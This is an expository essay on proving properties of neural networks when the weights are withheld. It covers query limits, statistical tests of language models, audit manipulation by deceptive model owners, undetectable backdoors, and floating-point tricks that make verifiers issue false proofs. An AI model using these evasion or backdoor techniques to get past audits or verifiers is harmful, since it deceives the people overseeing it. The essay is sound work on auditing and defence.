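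All of this requires a valid L. Every ReLU network has one, but finding it normally requires the weights. In the one-neuron network, L = 2 is the weight itself. For larger networks, a simple method adds up the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights, takes the largest sum in each layer, and multiplies these sums. For the two-input braking network, y = 1.5 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁), this gives 2·2 = 4, but the best possible constant is 2. The overestimate tends to grow with every layer, and a better bound requires more analysis of the same weights. Wu and colleagues also say that a tight constant is difficult to estimate.

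Queries can't replace this calculation, because the steepest slope a checker observes only shows that L is at least that large. In the network with the hidden spike, every pair of neighbouring queries from 0 to 1 shows a slope of 2, but the true slope reaches 102 between 0.94 and 0.95. To rule out such a slope, the checker would have to know already that there is no spike, which is what the checker needed L to prove.

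The owner could state a value for L, and some developers design networks so that L can't exceed a chosen limit. But a checker who can only query the network must trust the owner's statement about L, and the proof is only as reliable as that statement.

Other knowledge about the structure can help in the same way. If an engineer knows that the predicted life of an aircraft part never rises when a sensor reading rises, one query with every reading at its upper limit gives the lowest prediction for the whole range. Again, someone must first establish that the network is monotonic.

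#### Explanations are no substitute

An owner who won't reveal the weights might offer explanations of individual decisions. Two common methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, assign each input a number meant to show how much it contributed to the decision. A contribution of zero doesn't prove that the decision is independent of that input.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this doesn't follow. For almost any behaviour near the given input, and any contribution, there is a network that has both. This is because these methods also take into account how the network behaves far from that input, so changing the distant behaviour can produce the desired contribution. The theorem requires only that the type of network can produce simple piecewise linear functions.

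They also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, asking, for example, whether raising an input would raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing in almost all of these experiments. Simpler methods that use only the input's immediate neighbourhood sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on images.

### Rebuilding the network from its answers

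Queries can support a proof if the answers reveal the weights. For example, if the checker knows that a network has the form max(0, wx + b), the answers f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 3 show that b = 1 and w = 2. The checker can then prove properties of the network from the formula.

Something similar is possible for larger ReLU networks. Along any line through the input space, the network's output has a constant slope until some neuron switches on or off, and then the slope changes. By querying along many such lines, one can locate these changes and infer the weights of the neurons that cause them, layer by layer. Researchers have recovered small networks very precisely this way. One can then run an ordinary verifier on the recovered copy.

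So queries can sometimes reveal the weights, and a small network behind a precise interface may be less secret than its owner thinks. But the reconstruction depends on an assumption about the network's structure. A checker who wrongly assumes that f + s has one neuron would get w = 2 and b = 1 from the same two queries, and would accept a false claim as proven. More generally, a neuron that stays off during all the queries does not affect the answers. The copy is certain to be right only if the checker knows from another source how many neurons there are, and has found them all.

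The method also needs many queries with precise numerical outputs. An owner can block it by rounding the scores, returning only the label or limiting the number of queries. Even when the method succeeds, the proof still depends on the weights, which the checker has recovered from the query results.

### What random samples can show

Random samples can at least show that a decision is rare. If the network makes the decision for a share r of inputs, the chance that none of n independent random inputs leads to it is (1 − r)ⁿ, which drops to 5 percent when r is about 3/n. So if the decision never appears in a million random samples, its rate is below about three in a million with 95 percent confidence. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of its inputs.

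To show that the rate is below one in a billion, the tester needs three billion samples in which the forbidden decision never occurs. At a rate of three in a million, a service that makes a billion decisions a day would make the forbidden one 3,000 times a day.

The figure also holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the samples, so a test on summer road scenes doesn't cover snowy ones.

#### Statistical guarantees for language models

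For large language models, statistical guarantees are often the only ones available. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for stating exactly which prompts a test should draw from. The tester first builds a graph. In a test of harmful conversations, for example, each node is a harmful question, and lines connect questions with similar meanings. The program then follows random paths through the graph and puts the questions on each path to the model in order. It counts the harmful conversations and uses a standard formula, the Clopper–Pearson interval, to compute a range for the true rate of such conversations.

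In one test using driving scenes, Qwen-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, gave incorrect and unsafe responses for right turns in the rain with a probability of at least 90 percent. In another, the researchers found with 95 percent confidence that a small model, Qwen-3 (4B), has at least a 24 percent chance of revealing private email information when prompts try to extract it.

Chaudhary and colleagues argue that statistical checks from queries are the strongest guarantees attainable for such models in real use. They say white-box verification doesn't scale to these models, loses too much precision and requires weights that companies keep secret. They add that some failures are inevitable when there are so many possible inputs. If that is right, "this model never gives a harmful answer" is usually false, and access to the weights would not make it provable. It is then more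 useful to ask how often the model fails. For a small network in a control system, where "never" may well be true, a statistical guarantee is weaker than what a verifier could prove.

Some verifiers for ordinary networks also have a statistical mode. Kaulen and colleagues mention that NNV can use conformal prediction, a sampling method that scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

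#### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses samples to reach a conclusion about every input in a neighbourhood. It turns the network into a new classifier. To classify a picture, one adds random noise to it many times, queries the network about each noisy copy, and takes the label that comes up most often. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in each pixel, and the network gives the winning label to a share q of all possible noisy copies, where q is more than half. The new classifier then gives the same label to every picture within a distance of

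σ · Φ⁻¹(q)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the distance is the straight line between two pictures treated as points in space. With σ = 0.25 and q = 0.99, the distance is 0.58. If the change is spread evenly over 784 pixels, each pixel can change by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. If 688 noisy copies all get the label that the tester predicted, the tester can be 99.9 percent confident that q is at least 0.99.

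This works however irregular the original network is, because averaging over noise smooths out any spike. The noise alone determines how fast the averaged result can change, so the checker doesn't need to look inside the network. But the guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so it doesn't apply if the product runs the original network without noise. If the product does use smoothing, each decision takes many runs of the network. There is also a small chance that the samples were misleading.

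#### A competition tool that only runs the network

SobolBox, a tool in the 2025 competition, works from queries. It gets the network file like every other tool, but it only runs the network and doesn't analyse the weights. It spreads test points evenly over the situation, searches for more extreme outputs starting from the most promising points, and compares the highest and lowest outputs it finds with the property. If it finds no violation, it reports that the property holds. Its developer describes this verdict as "high-confidence but unsound".

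Kaulen and colleagues scored all the tools under two rules, because rounding differs between machines and a counterexample that violates a property on one computer can narrowly fail on another. The strict rule accepted only counterexamples that worked on the organisers' own machine, while the looser rule also accepted those that missed by up to a millionth. SobolBox gave 55 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample under the strict rule, and 437 under the looser one. α,β-CROWN gave none under either rule.

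The difference of 382 equals the drop in SobolBox's accepted "proofs", from 1,122 to 740. In these cases another tool had found an input whose output comes within a millionth of violating the property. Whether such properties are false is debatable, but sampling can't settle a question that depends on so small a margin.

Under the strict rule, SobolBox had more accepted proofs than the 1,074 of PyRAT, which computes its bounds from the weights. The organisers accept a report that a property holds unless another tool refutes it, so a correct guess scores as much as a proof. Many of SobolBox's remaining 740 answers may well be correct, but users have no way to tell which ones.

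### Owners who answer an audit differently

We have assumed so far that the network gives the checker the same answers as everyone else. But an owner who wants to pass an audit may change the network after the audit or give the checker false answers.

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, studied owners who change the network after the audit. The auditor can repeat old queries at any time, so the new network has to give the same answers to those, but it can behave differently on all other inputs. The auditor wants to estimate the difference between the rates at which two groups of people get a favourable decision. If the owner's networks are flexible enough to fit any data, the answer to one query gives no information about the others. Godinot and colleagues proved that no strategy for choosing queries can then do better than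 random sampling. They also point out that to prove the absence of misconduct, an auditor would have to query the entire input space.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much room such an owner has. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups and approves 600 in the first and 500 in the second, a gap of 10 percentage points. To widen the gap as far as possible, the lender would approve the other 400 in the first group and reject the 500 it had approved in the second. That makes N = 900 decisions that it would like to change. An auditor with a budget of B queries can fix at most B of these, so the gap can still grow by at least

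(N − B) / (size of the larger group)

If the auditor made 200 queries, all about the right applicants, the lender could still widen the gap by 700/1,000, from 10 to 80 percentage points. The auditor would need 900 queries to prevent any increase.

That is the worst case, in which the lender can change each decision separately. When Verma and colleagues tried the manipulation with actual classifiers, the gap grew by less, and larger audits reduced the increase further but didn't eliminate it. An auditor trying to prove that a decision never occurs is in an even weaker position, because changing the decision for a single unchecked applicant is enough to make the claim false.

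Access to the weights would not by itself solve this problem, because an owner can also replace a network after a verifier has proved something about it. A proof is useful only if someone makes sure that the same network stays in use.

Falsifying the answers during the audit can be even easier. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, consider an audit with 400 queries, 200 about each group. If the difference in approval rates is one percentage point above the permitted limit, the owner can hide this by falsifying two answers.

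Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had monitored the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to search its public library of advertisements for scams. According to the report, Meta repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found, so the regulators saw fewer scams than they would have with other search terms.

One defence is to include some queries whose true answers the auditor already knows, for example because the auditor sent them earlier as an ordinary customer. If the owner falsifies m of n answers and can't recognise the k control queries, the auditor catches at least one false answer with probability

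1 − (1 − m/n)^k

If the owner falsifies two of 400 answers, 20 control queries have only about a 10 percent chance of catching at least one of them. If the owner had to falsify 40 answers, the chance would be 88 percent.

The new protocol by Godinot and colleagues therefore forces a dishonest owner to falsify more answers. The owner must answer many more queries than the auditor intends to use. The auditor then retrieves only the answers it will use, through a cryptographic technique called private information retrieval. The auditor sends an encrypted request, and the owner's computer processes it with the whole table of answers and returns an encrypted result, so the owner doesn't learn which entries the auditor requested. A variant of the technique also lets the auditor check that the owner hasn't changed the table in the meantime.

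In an ordinary audit, the owner can see the 400 relevant answers and change just enough of them. Under the protocol, the owner has to reduce the difference across the whole set, and by more than the minimum, because the auditor's selection might by chance show a larger difference than the whole set does. Godinot and colleagues proved that the owner therefore needs substantially more false answers, which raises the risk of being caught. The protocol doesn't require the owner to alter the network or reveal anything about its weights, and it adds only a modest amount of computation.

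This makes it more likely that the auditor sees the network's real answers. But a claim that a decision never occurs still depends on the inputs that nobody queried, and an owner can hide unwanted behaviour there without falsifying any answers. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a developer can hide some behaviours in a network so that no efficient program could find them through queries.

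## Source code and weights: which internals a proof needs

A checker who can't get a proof from queries has to ask for something from inside the system. In public debate this is often "access to source code", the phrase Google used when it lobbied over the AI Act. But source code is only part of what a developer has, and a proof needs some of the other parts more:

| Item | What it contributes to a proof | What a checker can't do without it |
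|---|---|---|
| Training code | nothing directly, but it may suggest which properties to check | find out what the developer trained the network to optimise |
| Training data | nothing directly, but it may suggest which situations to check | trace a bad decision to the examples behind it |
| Network structure | the order of the operations and the place of each weight | turn the weights into a function |
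| Weights | the numbers in every bound or constraint | distinguish the network from others with the same structure |
| Code that runs the network | the way the product carries out the operations, including rounding | apply a result about the mathematical function to the running program |
| Code that prepares inputs and acts on outputs | the meaning of the network's numbers | connect the result to what the product does |

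A proof needs both the network's structure and its weights, which usually come in one file, such as the ONNX files that verifiers read. Suppose a checker has the weights of a one-neuron network, 2 and 1, but no record of which one multiplies the input. For x between 0 and 1, the output can be as low as 1 if the network is max(0, 2x + 1), but never falls below 2 if it is max(0, x + 2).

### All the code and no weights

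Imagine a checker who has every line of code that the developer wrote, but not the file with the weights. For the one-neuron network, the code that runs it might look like this:

```
def output(x, w, b):
    return max(0, w * x + b)
```

The claim is again that the output is at most 3 for every x between 0 and 1. This is true if the missing file contains w = 2 and b = 1, but false if b is 1.5 instead. The code is the same in both cases, so the checker can't tell which one holds. The code for a network with a million neurons has the same gap, with far more numbers missing. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) observes that the source code of a machine-learning system reveals the learning method but not the rule derived from the data.

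A checker who has the source code can train the network again to get a copy of the weights for the proof, if the checker also has the training data and the random numbers used in training, and can reproduce the calculations exactly. If anything differs, the checker may end up with a different network. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, by Cen and Alur, points out that the same training data or the same training procedure can lead to networks that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness.

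The random numbers used in training matter too. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in some types of network by tampering only with these numbers. The backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change a decision by slightly altering the input. Because the trainer still runs the agreed training program on the agreed data, a checker who read all the code and data would find nothing wrong with either.

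Training code can still reveal a likely problem. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, whose news feed algorithm around 2017 gave an emoji reaction five times as much weight as a "like", which unintentionally amplified emotional content. The company didn't detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen that weight earlier might have asked the company to justify it. But the auditor would have needed the trained system to prove what it always or never does.

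### Structure and weights but no code

A verifier needs only the file with the structure and weights to prove that the one-neuron network's output is at most 3 for every x between 0 and 1. The proofs in the yearly competition are all of this kind.

But the checker has no information about what x stands for. Suppose the product measures temperatures from 0 to 100 degrees. If its code divides each temperature by 100 before passing it to the network, the proof covers the whole range. If the code divides by 50 instead, x can reach 2 and the output can reach 5. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't apply to temperatures above 50 degrees.

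In the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system, the code around the networks chooses one of the 45 networks, scales the five measurements, and picks the advice with the lowest score. A checker who assumed that the highest score wins would prove the wrong property. The developer could explain this code in a document, but the proof would then depend on the document being accurate.

The surrounding code might also bypass the network in some cases, or use a different one when it detects an inspection. A verifier that reads only the network file can't rule this out.

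### Why the phrase fits ordinary software

In ordinary software, programmers write the decision rule themselves, so access to the source code gives access to the rule. Suppose a loan program contains the line "if income < 20000, refuse", and no other line can reverse a refusal. A checker can prove from the code alone that the program never approves anyone with an income below 20000. Kroll and colleagues call a fact like this, which holds for every input, an "invariant".

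#### What Volkswagen's software revealed

Volkswagen sold diesel cars that passed official emissions tests but in some cases emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. Regulators tested the cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds. The US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of cheating in September 2015. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues later worked out from the engine software how the cars recognised a test.

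When the engine starts, the software treats a test as possible unless the temperatures or the air pressure rule it out. It then compares the distance covered with the time elapsed. A car following an official test schedule covers a predictable distance in a given time, so the software stores an upper and a lower limit for each schedule, up to seven in later versions. Once the car has gone outside the limits for every schedule, the software switches to settings that suit the manufacturer better but pollute more.

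A car on the rollers follows the schedule and stays within the emissions limits, so repeating the official test would not have revealed the switch. Measurements on ordinary roads could show that emissions were too high, but the software showed what rule the car was following. Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers, said in a UC San Diego news release that testing on rollers is "just not enough anymore".

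The researchers didn't have the source code, so they analysed the machine code that runs in the cars, which contains the same rule in a form that is harder to read. They used technical documents that car-tuning enthusiasts trade online. They also wrote a program to look for this kind of comparison between distance and time, and it found a potential cheating device in 406 of 926 versions of the engine software.

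This doesn't prove that the other 520 versions were clean, because the program looked for only one pattern. It would have missed a device that the same researchers found by hand in the Fiat 500X. That car's software uses a timer to regenerate the nitrogen oxide trap less often after 1,600 seconds, roughly the length of a standard test.

Even in this case, the code was only part of the rule. Bosch wrote the software for both carmakers, and Contag and colleagues found no evidence that the carmakers wrote any of it. The carmakers set its constants, such as the distance limits and the 1,600 seconds. With different constants, the same code could have been harmless. Having Bosch's code without these constants would have been much like having a network's code without its weights.

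A neural network could contain a similar switch entirely in its weights. No line of code would then compare distance with time, and a person reading the program would find only multiplications, additions and ReLUs.

### Kroll and colleagues on disclosing code

Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an automated process is fair. They were responding to legal scholars who had called for more transparency.

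Disclosing source code may not be enough, partly because people miss errors when they read it. Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk, came from a common programming mistake. Anyone could read the code, but nobody noticed the mistake for two years, and the best commercial tools for finding such mistakes didn't detect it either. A program's behaviour can also depend on the time of day, other software on the same computer, or the version of a library it uses.

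Another reason is that people can't tell from the code whether an organisation used it. Kroll and colleagues discuss the US State Department's visa lottery. A corrupt official could run a fair lottery program again and again until a favoured applicant won. Someone who later examined the code, the list of applicants and the winning numbers would find no inconsistency.

Disclosure may be unnecessary because developers can design a system to produce evidence about itself, such as cryptographic proofs that keep the decision rule secret. Kroll and colleagues want such methods to guarantee "procedural regularity", meaning that the same rule, fixed in advance, applies to everyone. This guarantee doesn't prove that the rule never leads to a certain decision, but they also discuss ways to check a rule's content.

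They also claim that observers can never be certain that a system has a desired property unless someone designed it to guarantee that property. They base this on Rice's theorem, which states that for any nontrivial property of what programs do, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. But the theorem doesn't rule out an algorithm that works for a restricted class of programs, and they acknowledge that checks can work there. ReLU networks with known weights are such a class. Each one performs a fixed number of simple steps, which is why complete verifiers exist for them. Verifiers have proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks even though those networks came from ordinary training, which doesn't guarantee such properties.

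Their conclusion about source code still holds for property proofs. The code is not sufficient because it does not include the weights, and a proof about the mathematical network does not need the code.

### How much access auditors should get

Researchers also disagree about how much access auditors need in general. Cen and Alur argue that query access should be the minimum, mainly because an answer to a query is evidence about the actual trained system, whereas training data, training code or a structure without weights could belong to many different systems. Queries also let developers keep the design secret, and auditors can reuse the same test after the network's structure changes. They accept that some audits need more access, for example because the outputs don't reveal a developer's intentions. But they think auditors often don't need access to the entire development process, since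 a procedure meant for many systems can't be tailored to each one.

Casper and colleagues want auditors to have the weights, code, data, documentation and results of the developer's own tests. With the weights, auditors can compute gradients and use them to find failures much faster than by blind search. They can also train the model a little further to see whether harmful abilities the developer tried to remove come back. The development records help them focus on problems the developer hasn't already examined. Casper and colleagues add that query access doesn't let auditors study a product's filters separately from its network. If a forbidden answer never appears, auditors can't tell whether the network never produces it or a filter removes it.

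The results of a query-based audit may not match the system's behaviour in practice, even when auditors test the real product. Volkswagen's cars behaved differently when regulators tested them. Cen and Alur are therefore too optimistic when they write that the results are guaranteed to match, though they mention elsewhere that auditors may need protection against manipulation.

They also propose a way to decide when an audit needs more than queries, which is to treat the audit as a statistical test that starts from a presumption. One of their examples is a requirement that the worst result in a set of inputs S stays within a limit η:

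max over x in S of ℓ(f(x), x) ≤ η

Here ℓ measures how bad an output is. If ℓ is 1 for a forbidden decision and 0 for any other, and η is 0, this is the claim that the decision never occurs in S. If an auditor presumes that the system complies, one counterexample is enough to overturn that presumption, and queries may find one. If the auditor presumes that the system doesn't comply, the developer has to show that no counterexample exists, which query results alone usually can't do. The choice of presumption therefore affects who has a reason to offer the weights, or a proof based on them.

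A property proof requires more than Cen and Alur's minimum, but not everything on Casper and colleagues' list. Development records can help a checker choose what to prove, but a verifier doesn't use them.

### What the weights may still hide

Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some networks with one hidden layer, no efficient test can detect a backdoor, even with the full weights and training data. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes backdoors that no test can detect, however much computing power it uses.

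This doesn't contradict a proof of one stated property. A backdoor test checks whether someone tampered with the network, while a verifier checks whether any input in the situation leads to a forbidden output. If the verifier proves that none does, the network can't produce that output in that situation, even if it contains a backdoor.

The theorem limits which proofs are possible. In the backdoored networks of Goldwasser and colleagues, every input is close to another that gets the opposite decision. These networks are not robust, so a sound verifier can never prove that they are. If an efficient, sound verifier could often prove robustness to changes of the same size for honestly trained networks of the same type, its verdicts would distinguish honest networks from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out for any efficient program. So for these types of network, such a verifier must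 almost always fail to prove this robustness, even when the trainer was honest.

### Guard programs

Some "never" claims about a product can be proved without the weights. The developer adds a guard, a short ordinary program that checks each output before the product acts on it and replaces any forbidden one. A guard for a collision-avoidance system might look like this:

```
advice = network(measurements)
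if intruder_ahead_and_approaching(measurements):
    if advice == "clear of conflict":
        advice = "strong left"
```

Let G(x, y) be the product's final decision when the input is x and the network's output is y. The checker has to prove that

for all x in X and every possible y: G(x, y) is not the forbidden decision

The claim covers every output that any network could produce, so f and its weights don't appear in it. The proof works for a network of any size, including a language model, and remains valid if the developer retrains the network. "Access to source code" is therefore the right request for this kind of proof.

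A guard must detect the situation from the inputs and the forbidden decision from the output, and it needs a permitted decision to substitute. Many requirements on control systems meet these conditions. For example, a guard can keep a fan's speed between two limits by replacing any value outside them with the nearest limit. A guard can also stop a chatbot from ever printing a particular account number in digits, but it would need a separate rule for the same number written in words, and nobody could list every way to hint at it.

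A program can also change the inputs, for example by deleting the applicant's sex before an application reaches a loan network. If nothing else passes that information on, the network receives identical inputs for two applications that differ only in sex. As long as the network always gives the same answer to the same input, this proves the simple version of individual fairness. Kroll and colleagues mention blindness to a sensitive attribute as a policy that is easy to turn into a rule for software. But Kim (2017) replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that technical tools alone can't prevent discrimination, because its causes often lie in broader social processes and not in the code.

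Robustness is harder to guarantee in this way, because it concerns many inputs at once. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a surrounding program that uses randomised smoothing, which it can do without needing the weights. The added noise neutralises only backdoors that work through changes much smaller than the noise. A dishonest trainer who knows how much noise the program adds can plant a backdoor that uses larger changes, but too much noise makes the results less accurate.

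Guards don't help when recognising the situation is the hard part, as it is in braking for pedestrians. If the guard used a second network to recognise pedestrians, a checker would have to prove something about that network and would need its weights. Preventing a chatbot from giving harmful advice poses the same problem.

A guard also doesn't guarantee that the replacement decision is good. "Strong left" is poor advice if there is a second aircraft on the left. The proof holds for the product only if every output passes through the guard, so a checker has to see all the code between the network and the product's actions, including any setting that turns the guard off.

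## Whether the proof holds for the network in use

A correct proof about a network may not apply to the product that uses it. The verifier proves something about the function that the weights define in exact arithmetic, but the product runs a program that approximates this function on a chip that rounds after almost every step. The product might also contain a different network from the one the verifier checked.

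### Why the running network differs from the exact one

The common machine-learning libraries calculate in single precision by default, a format that uses 32 bits per number. It keeps only 24 binary digits, so after 2^24, or 16,777,216, the next number it can hold is 2^24 + 2. If a computer adds 1 to 2^24, the result lies halfway between the two, and the usual rule rounds it back down to 2^24. The sum

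2^24 + 1 − 2^24

therefore gives 0 in single precision if the computer works from left to right. Double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, gives the correct answer, 1. Single precision also gives 1 if the computer does the subtraction first, as in 2^24 − 2^24 + 1.

Every neuron computes a sum, often with hundreds of terms, and the ONNX file doesn't specify the order in which to add them. Cordeiro and colleagues list several things that affect this order. Processors that split a sum into parts and compute them in parallel can produce different results from one run to the next. Some libraries choose between several algorithms for the same layer depending on the workload. The software may also merge neighbouring layers to save time.

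Rounding can break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. The SoftSign function, x/(|x| + 1), never falls as x rises, and some networks use it because it takes little computation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives two inputs between which the single-precision version falls. For an input of 15 the output is 0.9375, but for an input of about 15.000003 it is about 0.93749994. The drop is less than a ten-millionth, but it makes "the output never falls" false for the running program.

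### Two verification problems

Szász and colleagues argue that verifiers have been solving the wrong problem. Suppose the network has been extended so that the property holds whenever its output is at least 0. Verifiers then try to prove that

for all x in X: f(x) ≥ 0

where f is the exact function. For a product, the claim should be

for all x in X that the machine can represent, and all z in r(x, E): z ≥ 0

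Here E is the environment, which includes the number format, hardware, software and order of operations. r(x, E) is the set of outputs this environment can produce for x, and it has more than one member if the order varies between runs. Neither claim implies the other, because the exact network might fail only at an input the machine can't represent, and the running network might fail only because of rounding.

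Many verifiers already account for rounding in their own calculations by rounding each lower limit down and each upper limit up. The limits therefore enclose the exact value, but the value the deployed network computes may still lie outside them. Suppose a neuron adds 2^24, 1 and −2^24, and the verifier does the subtraction first. No step needs rounding, so both of its limits are 1. A deployed network that adds from left to right in 32-bit floating point gets 0.

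If the verifier had followed the product's order, its limits after the first addition would have been 2^24 and 2^24 + 2, and its final limits would have been 0 and 2, which include both the exact and the computed result. Szász and colleagues prove that intervals always cover the computed value if the verifier follows the product's order and number format. There is no such guarantee if the order is unknown or variable. More advanced bound propagation has the same problem, because on a plain sum it does little more than interval arithmetic.

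A verifier can't solve this by assuming the worst order, because nobody knows an efficient way to find it. Sorting the terms from largest to smallest doesn't always produce it, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help either, because the result would still describe the exact network rather than the one in use.

They tested eight verifiers, two of them based on CROWN, on networks built to exploit the gap. These networks read handwritten digits with 98 percent accuracy in some environments and misread almost every digit in others. Changing from one picture at a time to ten on the same graphics processor was enough to make one network switch between the two behaviors. Each verifier was tested on four such networks and should not have proved robustness for any of the 100 test pictures. Every verifier wrongly reported robustness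 on at least two of the four networks.

One of the two networks that defeated every verifier did not misbehave in any of the eight environments the researchers tried. They argue that a verifier should have caught it anyway, because it is very hard to list all the orders of operations that a complex system might use. This demand is fair if the product will run on many kinds of machine, but someone who controls the machine could accept a weaker guarantee. The other network misbehaved after only a change between single and double precision, which is an ordinary choice for a developer.

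### Networks that nobody has tampered with

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) measured how much rounding matters for ordinary networks. The program he studied certifies a picture as robust if the winning score leads every rival by more than L·ε, where L is a Lipschitz constant of that lead and ε is the size of the change to the picture. The program calculates with exact fractions and has a computer-checked proof of correctness, but the proof assumes the network also computes exactly.

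Murray found false certificates for all three image networks he tried, but only for changes of between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. He then searched around every certified test picture for failures at the sizes of change that people care about, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits, and found none. Rounding errors in these networks are tiny, and most pictures pass the check by a wide margin. The search might have missed failures, but the result suggests that rounding is a minor concern for an honestly trained network in single precision if the property holds by a comfortable margin.

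The result was different when Murray altered the weights on purpose. The change lowered the digit network's accuracy only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the program still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test pictures. At least 24 of these certificates were false, because a picture within the permitted distance got a different label. For a similarly altered network that reads small colour photos, at least 7.9 percent of the certificates were false. An exact proof is therefore weaker evidence when the checker doesn't trust the network's supplier, as is often the case for outside checkers.

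Rounding also matters more in smaller number formats. When Murray ran the original networks in a 16-bit format, false certificates appeared for changes thousands of times larger than in single precision. Many AI chips use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers to save time and memory.

The 2025 competition provides evidence from a wider range of networks. Kaulen and colleagues scored the tools under two rules because a counterexample can work on one machine and fail on another, which they had not noticed in earlier years. Under the looser rule, which accepts counterexamples that miss by up to a millionth, CORA, NeuralSAT, NNV and PyRAT lost 51 of their 4,129 accepted proofs. These tools may have been right about the networks computed without rounding, but in about 1 percent of their proofs the margin was so small that rounding might determine whether a product has the property.

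This also affects anyone who uses a counterexample to accuse a developer. They should either run the input on the product itself or use one that violates the property by a clear margin. Kaulen and colleagues suggest research into counterexamples that work on all hardware.

### Ways to close the gap, and what they cost

#### A safety margin

A verifier can prove f(x) ≥ m instead of f(x) ≥ 0, for some small positive m. If rounding never shifts the output by more than m, the running network has the property too. Guessing m isn't enough for a proof, because a millionth may be ample for one network and far too small for another, such as one of Murray's altered networks.

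Murray found a way to calculate the margin. In single precision, each operation changes its result by at most one part in 2^24, apart from a tiny extra error for numbers very close to zero. For a sum of n products, the total error is then at most about

n · 2^−24 · (the sum of the products' absolute values)

in whatever order the computer adds them. For a neuron that adds 2^24, 1 and −2^24, this allows an error of about 6, which safely covers the actual error of 1. Murray's method carries such limits through the layers and certifies a picture x if

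(computed lead at x) − E₁ − L·ε − E₂ > 0

Subtracting E₁ gives a lower limit on the exact lead at x. Subtracting L·ε extends this limit to every picture within distance ε, and subtracting E₂ converts the result into a lower limit on the computed lead. The proof has to go through the exact lead because L applies only to the exact network. A rounded output can jump by a fixed step however close two inputs are.

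The stricter check certifies fewer pictures. Developers can recover some of the loss by also running the network in double precision before release and measuring how far the two versions differ. These are the percentages of test inputs that Murray's program certified:

| Test set | Assuming an exact network | Allowing for single precision | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
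| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| Colour photos (CIFAR-10) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| Particle collisions (HIGGS) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| Handwritten characters, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

The network for colour photos has the same design as the one for 62 classes of characters, so its size doesn't explain the larger loss. The photos have more input values, and those values are larger relative to the change ε, which makes the allowance for rounding large compared with L·ε. The method takes a few milliseconds per input on a laptop and rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false, but it certified nothing in the 16-bit format.

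Murray's limits hold for any order of addition, so they avoid much of the difficulty that Szász and colleagues describe. They still assume that each operation rounds separately and in the standard way. Merged operations and routines written for particular chips can break this assumption. Murray avoided running his networks in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because it replaces the smallest numbers with zero.

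#### Whole-number arithmetic

Fixed-point arithmetic stores every number as a multiple of a small unit, such as 1/256. Adding these numbers is the same as adding integers, so the order of addition doesn't change the result as long as no sum exceeds the format's largest value. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible way to get proofs that hold in practice, because developers can bound the rounding error.

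One drawback of integer networks is that they need different verification methods. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that mainstream verifiers such as α,β-CROWN represent values as real numbers. Low-precision numbers can also make a controller perform worse. Manino (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference*, describes a "dead zone" in which the controller loses its influence. For example, if a small deviation from the target rounds to zero, the controller doesn't correct it. The machine may then never settle exactly at its target, and an engineer can prove only that it gets close.

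#### Verifying the code

Programs that verify ordinary software can account for the actual number format and order of operations. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 pieces of neural network code in C for which the correct answer was known, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11 percent of cases and an incorrect one in 3 percent. They couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. These were 2024 versions, and Manino and colleagues report that such tools have been improving, though unevenly.

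A proof about C code still assumes that the compiler and the chip carry out the code as written. Verifying code for a graphics processor would be even harder, because the processor runs thousands of small calculations at once.

#### Fixing the order

A developer can also make the product calculate in the same order every time and have the verifier use that order. A small controller on a single processor core may already work this way. For larger systems, *TAO* (2025) notes that removing the variation slows the calculation and takes considerable engineering work.

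#### The access that each claim requires

Claims about the running network need more than the file with the structure and weights:

| Claim | What the checker needs besides the network file |
|---|---|
| The property holds in single precision for any order of addition | the number format, and evidence that every operation rounds in the standard way |
| It holds in one particular environment | the order of operations, which depends on the libraries, settings, hardware and number of inputs processed together |
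| It holds for the program as a whole | all the code that runs, including the libraries |

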